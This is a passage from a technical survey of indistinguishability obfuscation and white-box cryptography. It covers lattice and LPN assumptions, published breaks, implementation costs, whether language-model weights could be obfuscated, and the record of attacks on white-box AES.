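The three factors in the example are 1, 41 and 1, so the result is 41 instead of 1 and needs a correction of −40. The owner can't publish the correction, because its position would reveal where the LPN error is. Hiding a separate correction for every output, most of them zero, would take as much space as the output itself.

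Jain and colleagues solved this by arranging the corrections in a square matrix. With 10,000 outputs and three errors, a 100-by-100 matrix has at most three non-zero entries, so it is the product of a 100-by-3 matrix and a 3-by-100 matrix. The owner hides these 600 numbers instead of 10,000. The FE key recovers each correction by multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, which again takes only one hidden multiplication per term. The key uses the same formula for every output, so the formula doesn't reveal which outputs were wrong.

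One damaged seed bit can corrupt many outputs at once, so the full construction randomly assigns outputs to buckets and gives each bucket its own small matrix. Occasionally there are still too many errors for this to work, so the owner encrypts the same seed many times and uses the first copy with few enough errors. A hidden flag marks that copy, because publishing the choice would reveal information about its errors.

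This method needs LPN because its errors leave most equations exact. If LWE were used instead, every seed position would probably contain an error, and almost every output would need correcting.

### Fewer assumptions, and what they amount to

In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE from the list of assumptions in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0*. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, replaced the pseudorandom generator with sparse LPN, in which each equation is modulo 2 and involves only a few unknowns. Their construction still needs three assumptions, DLIN and two variants of LPN.

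All of these theorems are conditional. They show that anyone who breaks the obfuscator can also break at least one of the assumptions. Nobody has proved that any of the underlying problems is hard, and a proof for any one of them would also show that P ≠ NP.

Jain and colleagues call assumptions with a long history outside obfuscation "well-founded". Random linear codes, from which LPN derives, go back to the 1950s, and cryptographers have used LPN modulo 2 since 1994. Goldreich proposed local generators around 2000, and DLIN dates from 2004. People therefore had reasons to attack these problems long before iO depended on them. Cryptographers invented many of the earlier assumptions to justify an obfuscator, and several soon failed.

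Cryptographers usually call an assumption "standard" when they rely on it routinely, which describes LWE and DLIN better than the whole list. The version of LPN in the construction, with a large prime modulus and a low error rate, comes from more recent work on secure computation. The known attacks on it take at least about 2^(ℓ^(1−δ)) steps, where ℓ is the length of the secret and 1/ℓ^δ is the share of equations with errors. This is consistent with sub-exponential hardness but doesn't prove it. With only polynomial hardness, the four assumptions of 2021 give FE for all circuits but not iO.

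### What a quantum computer would break

Pairings rely on groups in which exponents are hard to find, and Shor's quantum algorithm finds them efficiently. Given g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(ys), a quantum computer could recover the exponents, calculate r and s by division, and check whether a fifth element is g^(r+s). This breaks DLIN, so the security proof of every obfuscator described so far in this section fails against quantum attackers.

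LWE and LPN have no known comparable weakness, so researchers have tried to build iO from lattice problems such as LWE alone. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) describes an approach common to many of these attempts. The owner encrypts a circuit so that anyone can compute an encrypted table of all its outputs, then publishes a short hint that lets anyone decrypt the table. The obfuscator may run for as long as it would take to write out the table, but the program it produces must be noticeably shorter than the table. If LWE is hard, such an obfuscator for circuits with small tables is enough to build iO for all circuits.

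The hint has to reveal the outputs without revealing the circuit. LWE does not guarantee security once an adversary has a hint, so each proposal adds its own assumption that the hint is harmless.

### Broken assumptions about hints

Gay and Pass proposed one of the first of these assumptions, a form of circular security. A circularly secure encryption scheme stays secure even when an adversary sees encryptions of the scheme's own secret key. Some forms of homomorphic encryption already rely on circular security. Gay and Pass also required the scheme to stay secure even if an adversary learns disguised information about the randomness used in encryption. Wee and Wichs proposed a related construction whose hints are functions of LWE secrets.

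Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to both assumptions in 2021. They showed that some implementations the assumptions allow are insecure, which refutes the assumptions as stated but doesn't necessarily break the obfuscators. Jain, Lin, Lou and Sahai found a polynomial-time attack directly on a third assumption, called subspace flooding.

Evasive LWE is a broader assumption. Suppose an adversary has s·B plus small errors, for a secret s and a public matrix B, along with a matrix K that satisfies B·K = P. Multiplying by K gives approximately s·P. Evasive LWE is the assumption that K is useful for nothing else. More precisely, if s·B and s·P, each with fresh errors, look random together, then s·B with errors still looks random to someone who has K. In the private-coin version, the adversary may also see other information, but not the random choices used to generate it.

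Döttling, Jain and colleagues used evasive LWE in 2024 to obfuscate pseudorandom functions. Hsieh and colleagues later found counterexamples to the private-coin assumptions behind this kind of obfuscation. B·K equals P exactly, but the two versions of s·P contain different errors, so they attacked the assumptions by analyzing the small errors left after multiplying by K. Their attack resembles those on multilinear maps, which many researchers had thought evasive LWE would avoid. Agrawal, Modi, Yadav and Yamada published attacks on evasive LWE in the same year.

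### Two replacements from 2025

Hsieh and colleagues responded with an assumption called circular security with random opening (CRO). The hint in CRO is a matrix R that shows how certain ciphertexts encrypt zero. The recipient can already calculate those ciphertexts from the public data, and multiplying the public key by R reproduces them exactly, leaving no error to study. R also looks random by itself, which blocks attacks that use only the hint. An attacker would have to combine R with the encrypted data in some less obvious way, and Hsieh and colleagues could not find such an attack with known techniques.

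*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) proposes the other replacement. It also uses homomorphic encryption and a decryption hint, but generates the hint with a secret trapdoor built from the NTRU problem, which also appeared in the attacks on GGH13. The security proof needs a new assumption, equivocal LWE. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) uses this obfuscator. That shows other cryptographers take it seriously but adds no evidence that it is secure.

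### Diamond iO

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) revisits the step from FE to iO. The recipient multiplies matrices instead of running an encryption algorithm inside every key. The main difficulty is letting the recipient insert their own input into encrypted data without exposing the secret.

In a simple version, the data for an input x is s·(A − x·G) plus errors, where A and G are public. If s and A were the same for every input, the recipient could subtract the data for x = 1 from the data for x = 0 to get s·G plus errors, and then easily calculate s. Using a different A for each input would prevent this but make the program exponentially large.

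Diamond iO changes the secret instead. The owner chooses two secret matrices for each input bit i, S(i,0) and S(i,1), and the secret for input 01 is s·S(1,0)·S(2,1). The owner publishes GGH15 encodings of these matrices, which work as they do in compute-and-compare obfuscation and let the recipient compute the secret in disguised form. With B(0), B(1) and B(2) as the masking matrices, the recipient starts with approximately s·B(0), multiplies by the encodings for 0 and then 1, and gets approximately s·S(1,0)·S(2,1)·B(2). The owner needs to publish only two encodings per input bit to cover the 2^n possible secrets for n bits.

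Another published matrix converts the result into data on which the recipient can evaluate an encrypted circuit. The method works for circuits whose outputs look random. To obfuscate an ordinary circuit, the owner combines its outputs with those of a hash function, and the recipient removes the hash values afterwards. The proof treats the hash function as a pseudorandom oracle, the idealisation used earlier for ideal obfuscation.

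The proof also needs LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE. Under all-product LWE, the data for all 2^n inputs jointly look random when their secrets are products of the same small set of matrices. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) describes an attempt to derive this assumption from LWE. The derivation worked for the part of the data that contains only the secrets and the matrices B(i), but failed for the part that contains the input because it needed the single public matrix A to fit a different LWE challenge for every input.

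Suegami argues that Diamond iO can avoid the recent attacks on evasive LWE by rounding certain values or by fixing the design of its pseudorandom function. The June 2026 revision also explains why a 2019 rank attack by Chen and others doesn't apply to all-product LWE. These arguments deal with known attacks, but the proof still depends on a type of assumption that has already failed in some forms.

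### Reducing the problem to pseudorandom functions

In December 2025, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan announced that an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions is enough to build one for all circuits, if LWE is sub-exponentially hard. The obfuscator for pseudorandom functions needs to satisfy only an average-case version of iO, also with sub-exponential security. If it and LWE both withstand quantum computers, so does the resulting obfuscator for all circuits.

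The construction replaces homomorphic encryption with a two-party computation that gives each party a number, and the two numbers add up to the output. Obfuscating a single family of functions now suffices, so designers and attackers can focus on that family. The result doesn't provide an obfuscator for it. Barak and colleagues showed that some pseudorandom functions have no VBB obfuscation, but this does not rule out the weaker guarantee needed here.

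In a second result, Branco and colleagues used LWE to construct the kind of small-table obfuscator described above, in the pseudorandom oracle model. This avoids new assumptions about hints, but it requires the idealisation to be sound for one particular function, and the proof covers only classical adversaries.

Montgomery and Patranabis (2025), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs*, instead build obfuscation from pseudorandom functions that let anyone add and multiply hidden keys by combining the functions' outputs. One way to build these functions uses a multilinear map that Ma and Zhandry proposed in 2018, which Montgomery and Patranabis believe nobody has broken. Earlier candidate multilinear maps have been broken, so this is a weaker foundation than the assumptions of Jain, Lin and Sahai.

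### Whether iO can rest on testable assumptions

Cryptographers call an assumption falsifiable if an efficient referee can play a game against an adversary and tell whether the adversary has won. LWE is falsifiable because the referee chooses whether to send real samples or random numbers, so it can check the adversary's guess. Ordinary iO is not, because the referee would have to check that the adversary's two circuits agree on every input. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) says that evasive LWE isn't falsifiable either, because it has to hold for every possible source of additional information.

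An obfuscator can be proven secure from falsifiable assumptions even though iO itself is not falsifiable. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction has such a proof against classical adversaries, so no theorem can show that such a proof is impossible unless one of their assumptions is false.

Some simpler foundations seem too weak for iO. Barhoush and colleagues cite a proof by Mahmoody and others that, under certain complexity assumptions, iO cannot be built from one-way functions and collision-resistant hash functions used as black boxes, meaning without looking at their code. Garg, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Obfuscation from All-or-Nothing Encryption Primitives*, studied similar limits for encryption in which a key reveals either the whole message or nothing, a category that does not include FE.

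Other researchers have weakened iO so that it can be tested. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) use an efficiently falsifiable variant to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length. The guarantee applies to two programs only if a particular formal system can prove them equivalent. Their construction does not need sub-exponentially hard iO, which earlier constructions of this kind required.

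The main theorem of Barhoush and colleagues concerns programs for quantum computers, so it doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks. They proved that, if a certain conjecture about quantum proofs holds, no security proof in a heavily restricted class can base iO for such programs on a true falsifiable assumption. The result doesn't cover obfuscators that output a quantum state.

In August 2026, it was still an open question whether indistinguishability obfuscation for ordinary programs could be made secure against quantum computers under well-studied falsifiable assumptions. Barhoush and colleagues report that nobody has built such an obfuscator or shown that the usual kinds of proof can't yield one. CRO, equivocal LWE and all-product LWE appear to have no published break, but all three date from 2025, so cryptographers have had little time to attack them.

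## The cost of obfuscating a program, and of obfuscating a model

The obfuscators in the last two sections run in polynomial time, but that can still be too long for any computer to finish in practice. Several teams have tried to build these obfuscators or parts of them, so there are some measurements as well as estimates.

### Password checks that fill gigabytes

In 2014, Apon, Huang and colleagues presented the first working cryptographic program obfuscator in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*. Like the 2013 candidate, it turns a program into pairs of matrices and encodes every matrix entry with a multilinear map, in this case CLT13. They tested it on password checks, using 32 processor cores and a machine with a terabyte of memory.

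| Password length | Time to obfuscate | Size of obfuscated program | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 minutes | 1.75 GB | 58 seconds |
| 12 bits | 81 minutes | 9.07 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| 16 bits | 6.5 hours | 31.1 GB | 11 minutes |

Apon and colleagues used a security parameter of 52, which they chose as the smallest reasonable value for an experiment. At that setting, the design is meant to keep an attacker's chance of success below 1 in 2^52. Ordinary encryption is usually designed for a security parameter of 128.

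The 16-bit check needs only 15 AND gates. As a branching program, it has 16 pairs of 18-by-18 matrices, with 10,368 entries that are each initially 0 or 1. CLT13 encodes each entry as a number of about 3.2 megabytes, modulo the product of 12,107 secret primes of 2,124 bits each. The encoded entries total about 33 gigabytes (31 GiB).

A longer password needs more and wider matrices. It also needs more and longer primes, because every extra multiplication adds noise. By the same formulas, an obfuscated program that compares a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image with one secret image would take up about 5 exabytes, or 5 billion gigabytes.

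The 16-bit check has 65,536 possible inputs, so the owner could publish a complete table of its outputs in 8 kilobytes. Apon and colleagues wanted to show that a general method works at all, and they point out that a hash protects a password with far less computation. They also published an obfuscated 14-bit check as a challenge. Bernstein, Hülsing, Lange and Niederhagen found a much faster way to run it. They tried the 16,384 possible inputs on 22 machines and found the password in about 17.5 minutes, without needing to break the multilinear map.

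### Hiding the shape of the circuit

Apon and colleagues saved work by not hiding which input bit each step reads. This is harmless for a password check, but a general obfuscator has to hide that information. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues, in *Idea* (2015), tried to implement the core of the 2013 candidate with this protection. Their design uses a universal circuit, which takes a description of another circuit as an extra input and evaluates that circuit, so all programs up to a given size have the same shape. But the universal circuit is much deeper than the original, and converting it to matrices can quadruple the number of steps for each layer of depth.

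A circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers has a complete multiplication table of 16 entries. Banescu and colleagues estimated that obfuscating this circuit would take 10^27 years on one 2.6 GHz processor and 20 zettabytes (20 trillion gigabytes) of memory, and that each run of the obfuscated circuit would take 130 million years.

These figures are extrapolations. Banescu and colleagues never got the zero test to work, so they never ran an obfuscated program. They also used a simple and inefficient universal circuit, and they call their figures an upper bound that better engineering might reduce dramatically. But the estimate assumes much smaller matrices than the 2013 construction requires, so it is too low in that respect.

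### Diamond iO in practice

Machina iO, a team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE research group, is implementing Diamond iO, the lattice scheme from the previous section. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter about a podcast interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

That looks worse than the 2014 result, but Diamond iO doesn't depend on the multilinear map that Apon and colleagues used, and it has a security proof under stated lattice assumptions. The proof didn't cover the 2025 software because the software was incomplete. In June 2025, Suegami told a workshop that the software could perform only linear operations on homomorphically encrypted data, that the team could not prove its pseudorandom function secure, and that the parameters might be too optimistic. The software encrypted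 a stored key instead of the whole circuit, and it left out the hash step that turns the scheme into iO. The team had fully implemented its new method for inserting the recipient's input.

That method replaces the old step from functional encryption (FE) to iO. In the June 2026 revision of the paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that the new step is at least 2^118 times faster. It accounts for less than 10^−31 per cent of the time needed to evaluate an obfuscated program, and FE decryption takes up most of the rest.

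This percentage also means that a complete evaluation takes more than 10^33 times as long as the improved step. If that step took a nanosecond, the evaluation would take over 10^24 seconds of computing, or about 3 × 10^16 years. Suegami and colleagues have removed one bottleneck, but the remaining one makes the scheme unusable at the size they analysed.

PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026. Obfuscation at that length would do something a lookup table can't, because the table would need 2^64 rows, or about 18 billion billion. In May 2026 the roadmap was 10 per cent complete, and the team began a four-part series on homomorphic encryption in which each decryption key works for only one circuit. In August, PSE still listed no post announcing a 64-bit result.

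### A demonstration that needs secure hardware

Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) claim in *HardCODE* "the first practical demonstration of iO", with very small overheads. They obfuscated C-17, the smallest circuit in ISCAS-85, a collection engineers use to test chip-design tools. C-17 has six gates, five inputs and two outputs, so its truth table has 32 rows.

The security assumptions matter more than the size of the example. The recipient gets a tamper-proof hardware module that stores a secret key. Saha and colleagues call the result hardware-based indistinguishability obfuscation, and their proof assumes that nobody can read the key. The proof also relies on a one-way function and on heuristic assumptions about substitution-permutation networks, which alternate small lookup tables with rearrangements of bits. Saha and colleagues took their network from PRESENT, one of many block ciphers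 that use such networks.

This may be useful to an owner who trusts the module. But the claim isn't about a program that anyone can copy and run on their own machine, so it is weak evidence of how close software-only iO is to practical use.

### Seven billion weights in gates

Take a language model with 7 billion weights, and suppose that the weights and the numbers passing between layers are all rounded to 8 bits. To produce one token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes about 7 billion multiply-adds, and ordinary long multiplication gives the number of gates for each:

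- Multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other takes 64 AND gates.
- Adding up the eight resulting rows takes seven additions of about 8 bits, or 56 one-bit adders. At five gates per adder, that is 280 gates.
- Adding the product to a 32-bit total takes 32 more adders, or 160 gates.

The total is 504 gates per multiply-add, or about 3.5 trillion gates per token. A design tool could remove some of these gates because the weights are fixed, but the count leaves out the activation functions and the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens. Adjusting for both would leave the order of magnitude about the same.

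The model needs about 235 billion times as many gates as the 16-bit password check. If the program size and running time measured by Apon and colleagues grew only in proportion to the number of gates, the obfuscated model would fill 7 zettabytes and take almost 5 million years to produce a token. Both grew much faster in their experiments, where doubling the password's length from 8 to 16 bits multiplied the program's size by 18. Their method also needs a separate obfuscated program for every output bit. The model would still be more than 200,000 times too large for a later obfuscator that handled programs a million times larger than the password check.

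The length of the input is a separate problem. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes 15 bits, so a 64-bit input holds four tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 15,000 bits. In the project proposal *MachinaIO*, Suegami and Bottazzi say that matching the security proof would require some parameters to grow on the order of 2^L for an input of L bits. They plan to ignore this until they develop a production-level application, because smaller parameters don't necessarily let anyone attack the program. That is reasonable for a prototype, but an owner who released a model with smaller parameters would lose the proof, which is the main reason to choose iO over ways of disguising weights that need less computation.

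### Obfuscating only a decryptor

The 2013 candidate included a way to avoid obfuscating trillions of gates. The recipient runs the model under homomorphic encryption, and the owner obfuscates only a small decryptor, which checks a proof of that run before releasing the answer. For a language model, the proof would be a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that the encrypted answer came from running the published model on a prompt. Without this check, the recipient could submit the encrypted weights and the decryptor would decrypt them.

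In this design, the decryptor's size depends on the encryption scheme and the proof system, but hardly at all on the number of weights. Sora and Enrico base much of their optimism on this, because faster homomorphic encryption and faster proofs would also make iO more efficient. They cite a 2017 benchmark of one likely bottleneck, evaluating gates on the kind of lattice encodings that Diamond iO uses. The benchmark took 9.4 seconds to evaluate a tree of NAND gates with 1,024 inputs, or about 9 milliseconds per gate. It measured only gate evaluation and didn't obfuscate a program.

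The decryptor is still far beyond present software because it has to take the proof as part of its input. Sora and Enrico say lattice-based proofs are larger than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, which is over a thousand times the 64-bit target. In mid-2025, their implementation could handle only "a few input bits". PSE scheduled the first work on checking proofs inside an obfuscated program for the last quarter of 2026, and more for 2027.

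Even if the decryptor took little compute, the recipient would have to run the whole model under homomorphic encryption. Cheerla and colleagues found that this slowed a two-layer network by a factor of more than 20,000. If the same factor held for a large model, a token that normally takes a twentieth of a second to generate would take about 17 minutes. The 2013 design encrypts the program twice, which would double the time.

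The recipient's computer would then have to prove that it had carried out this enormous computation correctly, and producing the proof could take more work than the computation itself. The owner only has to obfuscate the model once, but the recipient has to repeat the encrypted run and the proof for every answer. Customers might therefore reject such a model even if iO became practical.

### How cheap obfuscation could be in theory

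No known theorem proves that obfuscation must add this much overhead. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved the first general lower bound on the size of obfuscated circuits. For circuits with several outputs and s gates, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator must add at least on the order of s/log s gates, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For 3.5 trillion gates, s/log s is about 84 billion, or 2.4 per cent of the original, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

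The proof uses the problem of finding the smallest circuit for a given function. Lu and colleagues show that even approximating the size of that circuit closely is NP-hard when the function has several outputs. The theorem's condition is unavoidable, because an obfuscator that searches through all circuits adds no gates, and it would be efficient if NP problems were easy. Lu and colleagues have no such bound for circuits with a single output.

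Existing constructions come fairly close to this limit in output size. Lu and colleagues cite an obfuscator whose output is twice as long as the original program, plus a polynomial in the input length. In principle, a 7-gigabyte model could then become a file of 14 gigabytes plus a term that doesn't depend on the number of weights. But that term includes the overhead of the underlying obfuscator that makes present schemes unusable, and the formula doesn't cover running time.

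*Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, by Shi, Ma and Dai, presents a scheme whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the program plus the size of a formal proof that two programs are equivalent. The security guarantee covers only pairs of programs for which such a proof exists.

### Paying only for the secret part

A program may contain a large public part and a small secret one. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) constructs obfuscators whose output grows only with the size of the secret part, however long the public part or the input is. In simplified form, the obfuscated program stores a short hash of the public part. The recipient supplies the public part at each run, and the program checks it against the hash before using it.

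This helps little when all the weights are secret, because the secret part is then nearly the whole model. An owner who had adapted a public model could benefit more. If the public model had 7 billion weights and the owner's secret changes were 10 million numbers, the size of the obfuscated program would grow only with the 10 million. The recipient would still have to run all 7 billion weights through the obfuscated computation, so the owner's program would be smaller but not much faster.

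Lu and colleagues considered small obfuscated circuits that can look up entries in a large public database. They proved that iO for such circuits is impossible unless NP problems are easy, even if the obfuscated circuit may be polynomially larger than the original. Jain and colleagues take this to mean that a succinct obfuscator is unlikely to run in less time than it takes to read the public part. The usual language model reads all its weights for each token anyway, so this particular limit matters little to its owner.

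The basic construction by Jain and colleagues protects only pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in Cook's theory PV, a formal system for reasoning about efficient computation. To extend the guarantee to all equivalent programs, they need one of two tools. One is witness encryption with very short ciphertexts, where anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can decrypt the message. Jain and colleagues rely on Lu's team for limits on size, but they also prove that any fully succinct obfuscator would yield these tools, so no such construction can do without them. Nobody has built either tool in the required form from standard assumptions.

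A fully succinct obfuscator would also reduce the overhead of the padding that iO's best-possible guarantee requires. Jain and colleagues show how to replace the padding with a public random string of the same length, which keeps the obfuscated program close to the size of the original. The recipient still needs the string to run the program, so the total data stays about the same size.

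## White-box cryptography and its record

Indistinguishability obfuscation takes too much computation to use, but companies have long shipped software that is supposed to hide a secret from whoever runs it. The secret is usually a short encryption key, and cryptographers call the design and study of such software white-box cryptography. Like the recipient of a model, the attacker can read the whole program, watch every step and change anything.

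*White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (Chow, Eisen et al., 2002) began the academic study of white-box cryptography. The applications it lists include satellite pay-television boxes, video on demand and copy protection. WhibOx, which runs contests in the field, adds mobile payments. A pay-television customer already has a program that decrypts films, so the broadcaster mainly wants to stop them from extracting the key. A customer who extracted the 16-byte key could email it to thousands of people, who could then decrypt the films without paying.

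### Turning the key into tables

AES, the standard cipher that Chow and colleagues chose, encrypts 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. A typical round XORs each byte with a byte of key material, replaces the result using a fixed public table called the S-box, and mixes the bytes in groups of four. An ordinary AES program holds the key in memory, where an attacker can find it.

Chow and colleagues merge each key byte k into the S-box S to make a new table T(x) = S(x XOR k). This alone does not hide k, because S is public and anyone can compare the two tables. They therefore publish a disguised table that undoes a random scrambling f of the input, applies T, and scrambles the result with a second random scrambling g. The next table starts by undoing g, so the scramblings cancel and the final output is correct.

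For a two-bit example, suppose S sends 00, 01, 10 and 11 to 01, 11, 00 and 10, and the key is 10. Then T(00) = S(10) = 00. An attacker who saw T would know the key at once, because 10 is the only input for which S gives 00. The disguise works as follows:

| x | Scrambled input f(x) | T(x) | Scrambled output g(T(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 00 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
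| 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The program contains only the second and fourth columns, as a table that sends 00 to 00, 01 to 10, 10 to 11 and 11 to 01. The key 01 would give the same table if f instead sent 00 to 10, 01 to 01, 10 to 00 and 11 to 11. Each of the four keys can produce this table with some choice of f, so the table reveals nothing about the key. Muir (2013) explains in *A Tutorial on White-box AES* that the same is true of each full-size table that contains a key byte.

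The full design also disguises the mixing step, including its XORs. A table that XORs two scrambled values needs an entry for every possible pair, so Chow and colleagues scramble only four bits at a time, which keeps each such table to 256 entries. They add random linear transformations to spread information across the four-bit pieces. The program has 770,048 bytes of tables and makes 3,104 lookups per run, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for a standard version.

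Someone could still copy the whole program and use it in place of the key. To prevent this, Chow and colleagues also scramble the program's overall input and output. In Muir's example, the server that supplies a film scrambles the input and the viewing software unscrambles the output, so the decryption program is of little use by itself.

### Solving for the scramblings

Chow and colleagues supported their design by counting the combinations of scramblings that could produce the same table. The count for the weakest tables was about 2^48, which they estimated would take three days to search at a billion steps a second. They warned that such counts are little evidence of security if an attacker can avoid the search.

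Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi found a way to do that in 2004. As Muir describes it, their attack studies groups of tables together:

1. The attacker treats the tables that process four bytes in one round as a single unit. The scramblings inside the unit cancel, which leaves only those on its four input bytes and four output bytes.
2. They hold the last three input bytes fixed and record the first output byte for all 256 values of the first input byte. Then they change the second input byte and record the outputs again.
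3. They match each old output with the new output for the same first input byte. The matching doesn't depend on that byte's scrambling or key. It amounts to unscrambling the output, XORing it with an unknown constant, and scrambling it again.
4. Repeating this for every value of the second byte gives 256 such matchings. They combine in the same way as bytes under XOR, and this structure reveals the output scrambling except for an unknown linear transformation and constant.
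5. The four output bytes mix the same inputs in publicly known proportions, which lets the attacker work out the rest. One round's output scramblings are the next round's input scramblings, so the attacker can strip both from a round and read its key bytes.

Recovering each scrambling up to that linear part takes about 2^24 steps. The attack covers three rounds with 16 scramblings each, so the total is about 800 million steps, which one computer can do easily. Trying every key would take up to 2^128 attempts.

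The attack succeeds even though no table reveals its key byte on its own. Schemes that multiply weight matrices by random matrices that later cancel could fail in the same way, because the program as a whole may reveal the weights even if each disguised matrix looks random.

### Matching guesses to memory

A company could respond by keeping its design secret. Teuwen's *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough* (2016) observed that many companies sold "secure" white-box products with unknown designs, although researchers had broken every published design. *White-Box Cryptography* (Bos, Hubain and colleagues, 2017) extended a 2016 paper on an attack that requires neither knowledge of the tables nor laborious reverse engineering.

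The attack, called differential computation analysis, adapts a method for recovering keys from smart cards by measuring their power consumption. In software, the attacker can record the computed values directly, without measurement error. Charlès and Udovenko explain the procedure in *S5*. The attacker runs the program on many known inputs and records every bit it computes. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker then predicts one bit of the S-box output on each input. The value whose predictions correlate best with some recorded bit is probably right. Covering all 16 key bytes takes only 4,096 sets of predictions.

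Scrambling four bits at a time often leaves such correlations. A scrambled bit is uncorrelated with an original bit only if the two match for exactly 8 of the 16 possible four-bit values, and for any given pair of bits, only about 38 per cent of random four-bit scramblings meet that condition.

Designers responded by splitting each bit into several random-looking shares that XOR to the original, so that no single recorded bit correlates with the prediction. Bos and Michiels point out that an attacker can disable the machine's source of randomness. Attackers also learned to find the combination of recorded bits that equals a prediction by solving linear equations, which works because the records contain no errors. Splitting the bits nonlinearly blocked this attack, but Charlès and Udovenko report that a 2024 attack broke the last viable scheme of that kind.

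Their own replacement comes with proofs against several known types of automated attack, but they say that stopping even one class of attack is an open question. The replacement doesn't address attackers who alter values during a run or analyse the code.

### Four contests

The WhibOx contests have tested white-box programs in public since 2017. Designers post source code containing a secret key, without having to explain their methods, and anyone can try to extract the key. The first two contests used AES, and the next two used ECDSA, a digital signature scheme, so the secret in those was a signing key.

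| Edition | Cipher or scheme | Entries | Broken by the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 24 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 97 | At most 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | 47 | Almost 5 days |

The three AES programs that WhibOx (2019) listed as unbroken when the contest closed were broken later, so no entry in any edition has kept its key secret. Most entries were broken much sooner than the record-holders. In *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation*, Goubin, Paillier and colleagues (2018) report that 86 per cent of the 2017 entries survived for less than a day. WhibOx (2021) credited one team with breaking 92 programs, and the leading team in WhibOx (2024) broke 46.

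Only Goubin's team broke the 2017 winner, a 28-megabyte program by Biryukov and Udovenko. It contained about 1,200 functions with meaningless names, but only 20 of them were distinct. It also ran 4,096 AES computations in parallel, nearly all with fake keys. The team isolated a real computation as a circuit of about 600,000 gates, then ran it many times to find gates that were constant, duplicated or irrelevant to the result. Removing these left about 280,000 gates. The team then diagrammed how the remaining gates depended on one another, found clusters that matched the S-boxes, and used algebra to recover the key from them.

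Commercial products may do better than contest entries. ECRYPT's *White-box cryptography* notes that a secret design can be hard to break in practice because attacks on published designs don't apply to it directly. But contest entrants could also keep their designs secret, and the 2019 rules allowed them 50 megabytes of source code and one second of running time to encrypt 16 bytes. Similar overhead on every operation would make a large model impractical to run.

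### Protection for a limited time

Chow and colleagues wanted enough protection to be commercially useful, as smart cards are despite regular reports of successful attacks, but they never promised lasting secrecy. They recommended replacing the software regularly, so that each version has to resist attack only for a limited time. They also suggested giving customers differently scrambled copies, to hinder ready-made attacks, and tying the software to particular hardware. The slides for Teuwen's talk similarly say that a design succeeds if attacking it costs more than the attacker gains.

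This argument is sound for a key that protects one film or one week of broadcasts. Once the broadcaster changes the key, the old one can't decrypt anything new, and a 28-day delay may cover the period when the film earns most of its money.

Weights don't expire in this way. An owner can release a better model, but the stolen one will still work. Scrambling each copy differently also offers less protection, because if the copies all contain the same weights, breaking the weakest one exposes the model for everyone. Delay still helps when models become outdated quickly, since a thief who needs a year may end up with a model nobody wants to buy. It helps much less when the owner wants to keep a dangerous capability from being modified, because the capability may remain dangerous after the model stops being competitive.

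### How far the comparison with weights holds

The record of white-box AES doesn't prove that model weights can't be hidden. Muir points out that the successful attacks exploit details of particular ciphers, and that there is no evidence that common ciphers belong to the special family for which virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation is impossible. A neural network has no S-box to attack. Its owner can also change the architecture or retrain the model to suit an obfuscation method, whereas an AES program must compute AES exactly.

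Some designers have used similar freedom to invent new ciphers. *White-box Cryptography Revisited* (Bogdanov and Isobe, 2015) proposes a family called SPACE. Such ciphers use large tables in place of a short key, so a thief has to copy out a lot of data. Model weights are already large, but their size does not protect the owner from a recipient who has the whole file.

A model's large number of weights protects them less than it might seem, because computation analysis recovers a key one byte at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the secret's length. If an attacker could test 8-bit weights one at a time, 7 billion weights would require about 1.8 trillion guesses, which is well within reach of a large computer. Testing them separately may not be possible, because a neuron adds up many products before producing an output. But approximate weights are still useful to an attacker,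 whereas an AES key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. Ryffel and colleagues, for example, cut a digit classifier's weights to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy.

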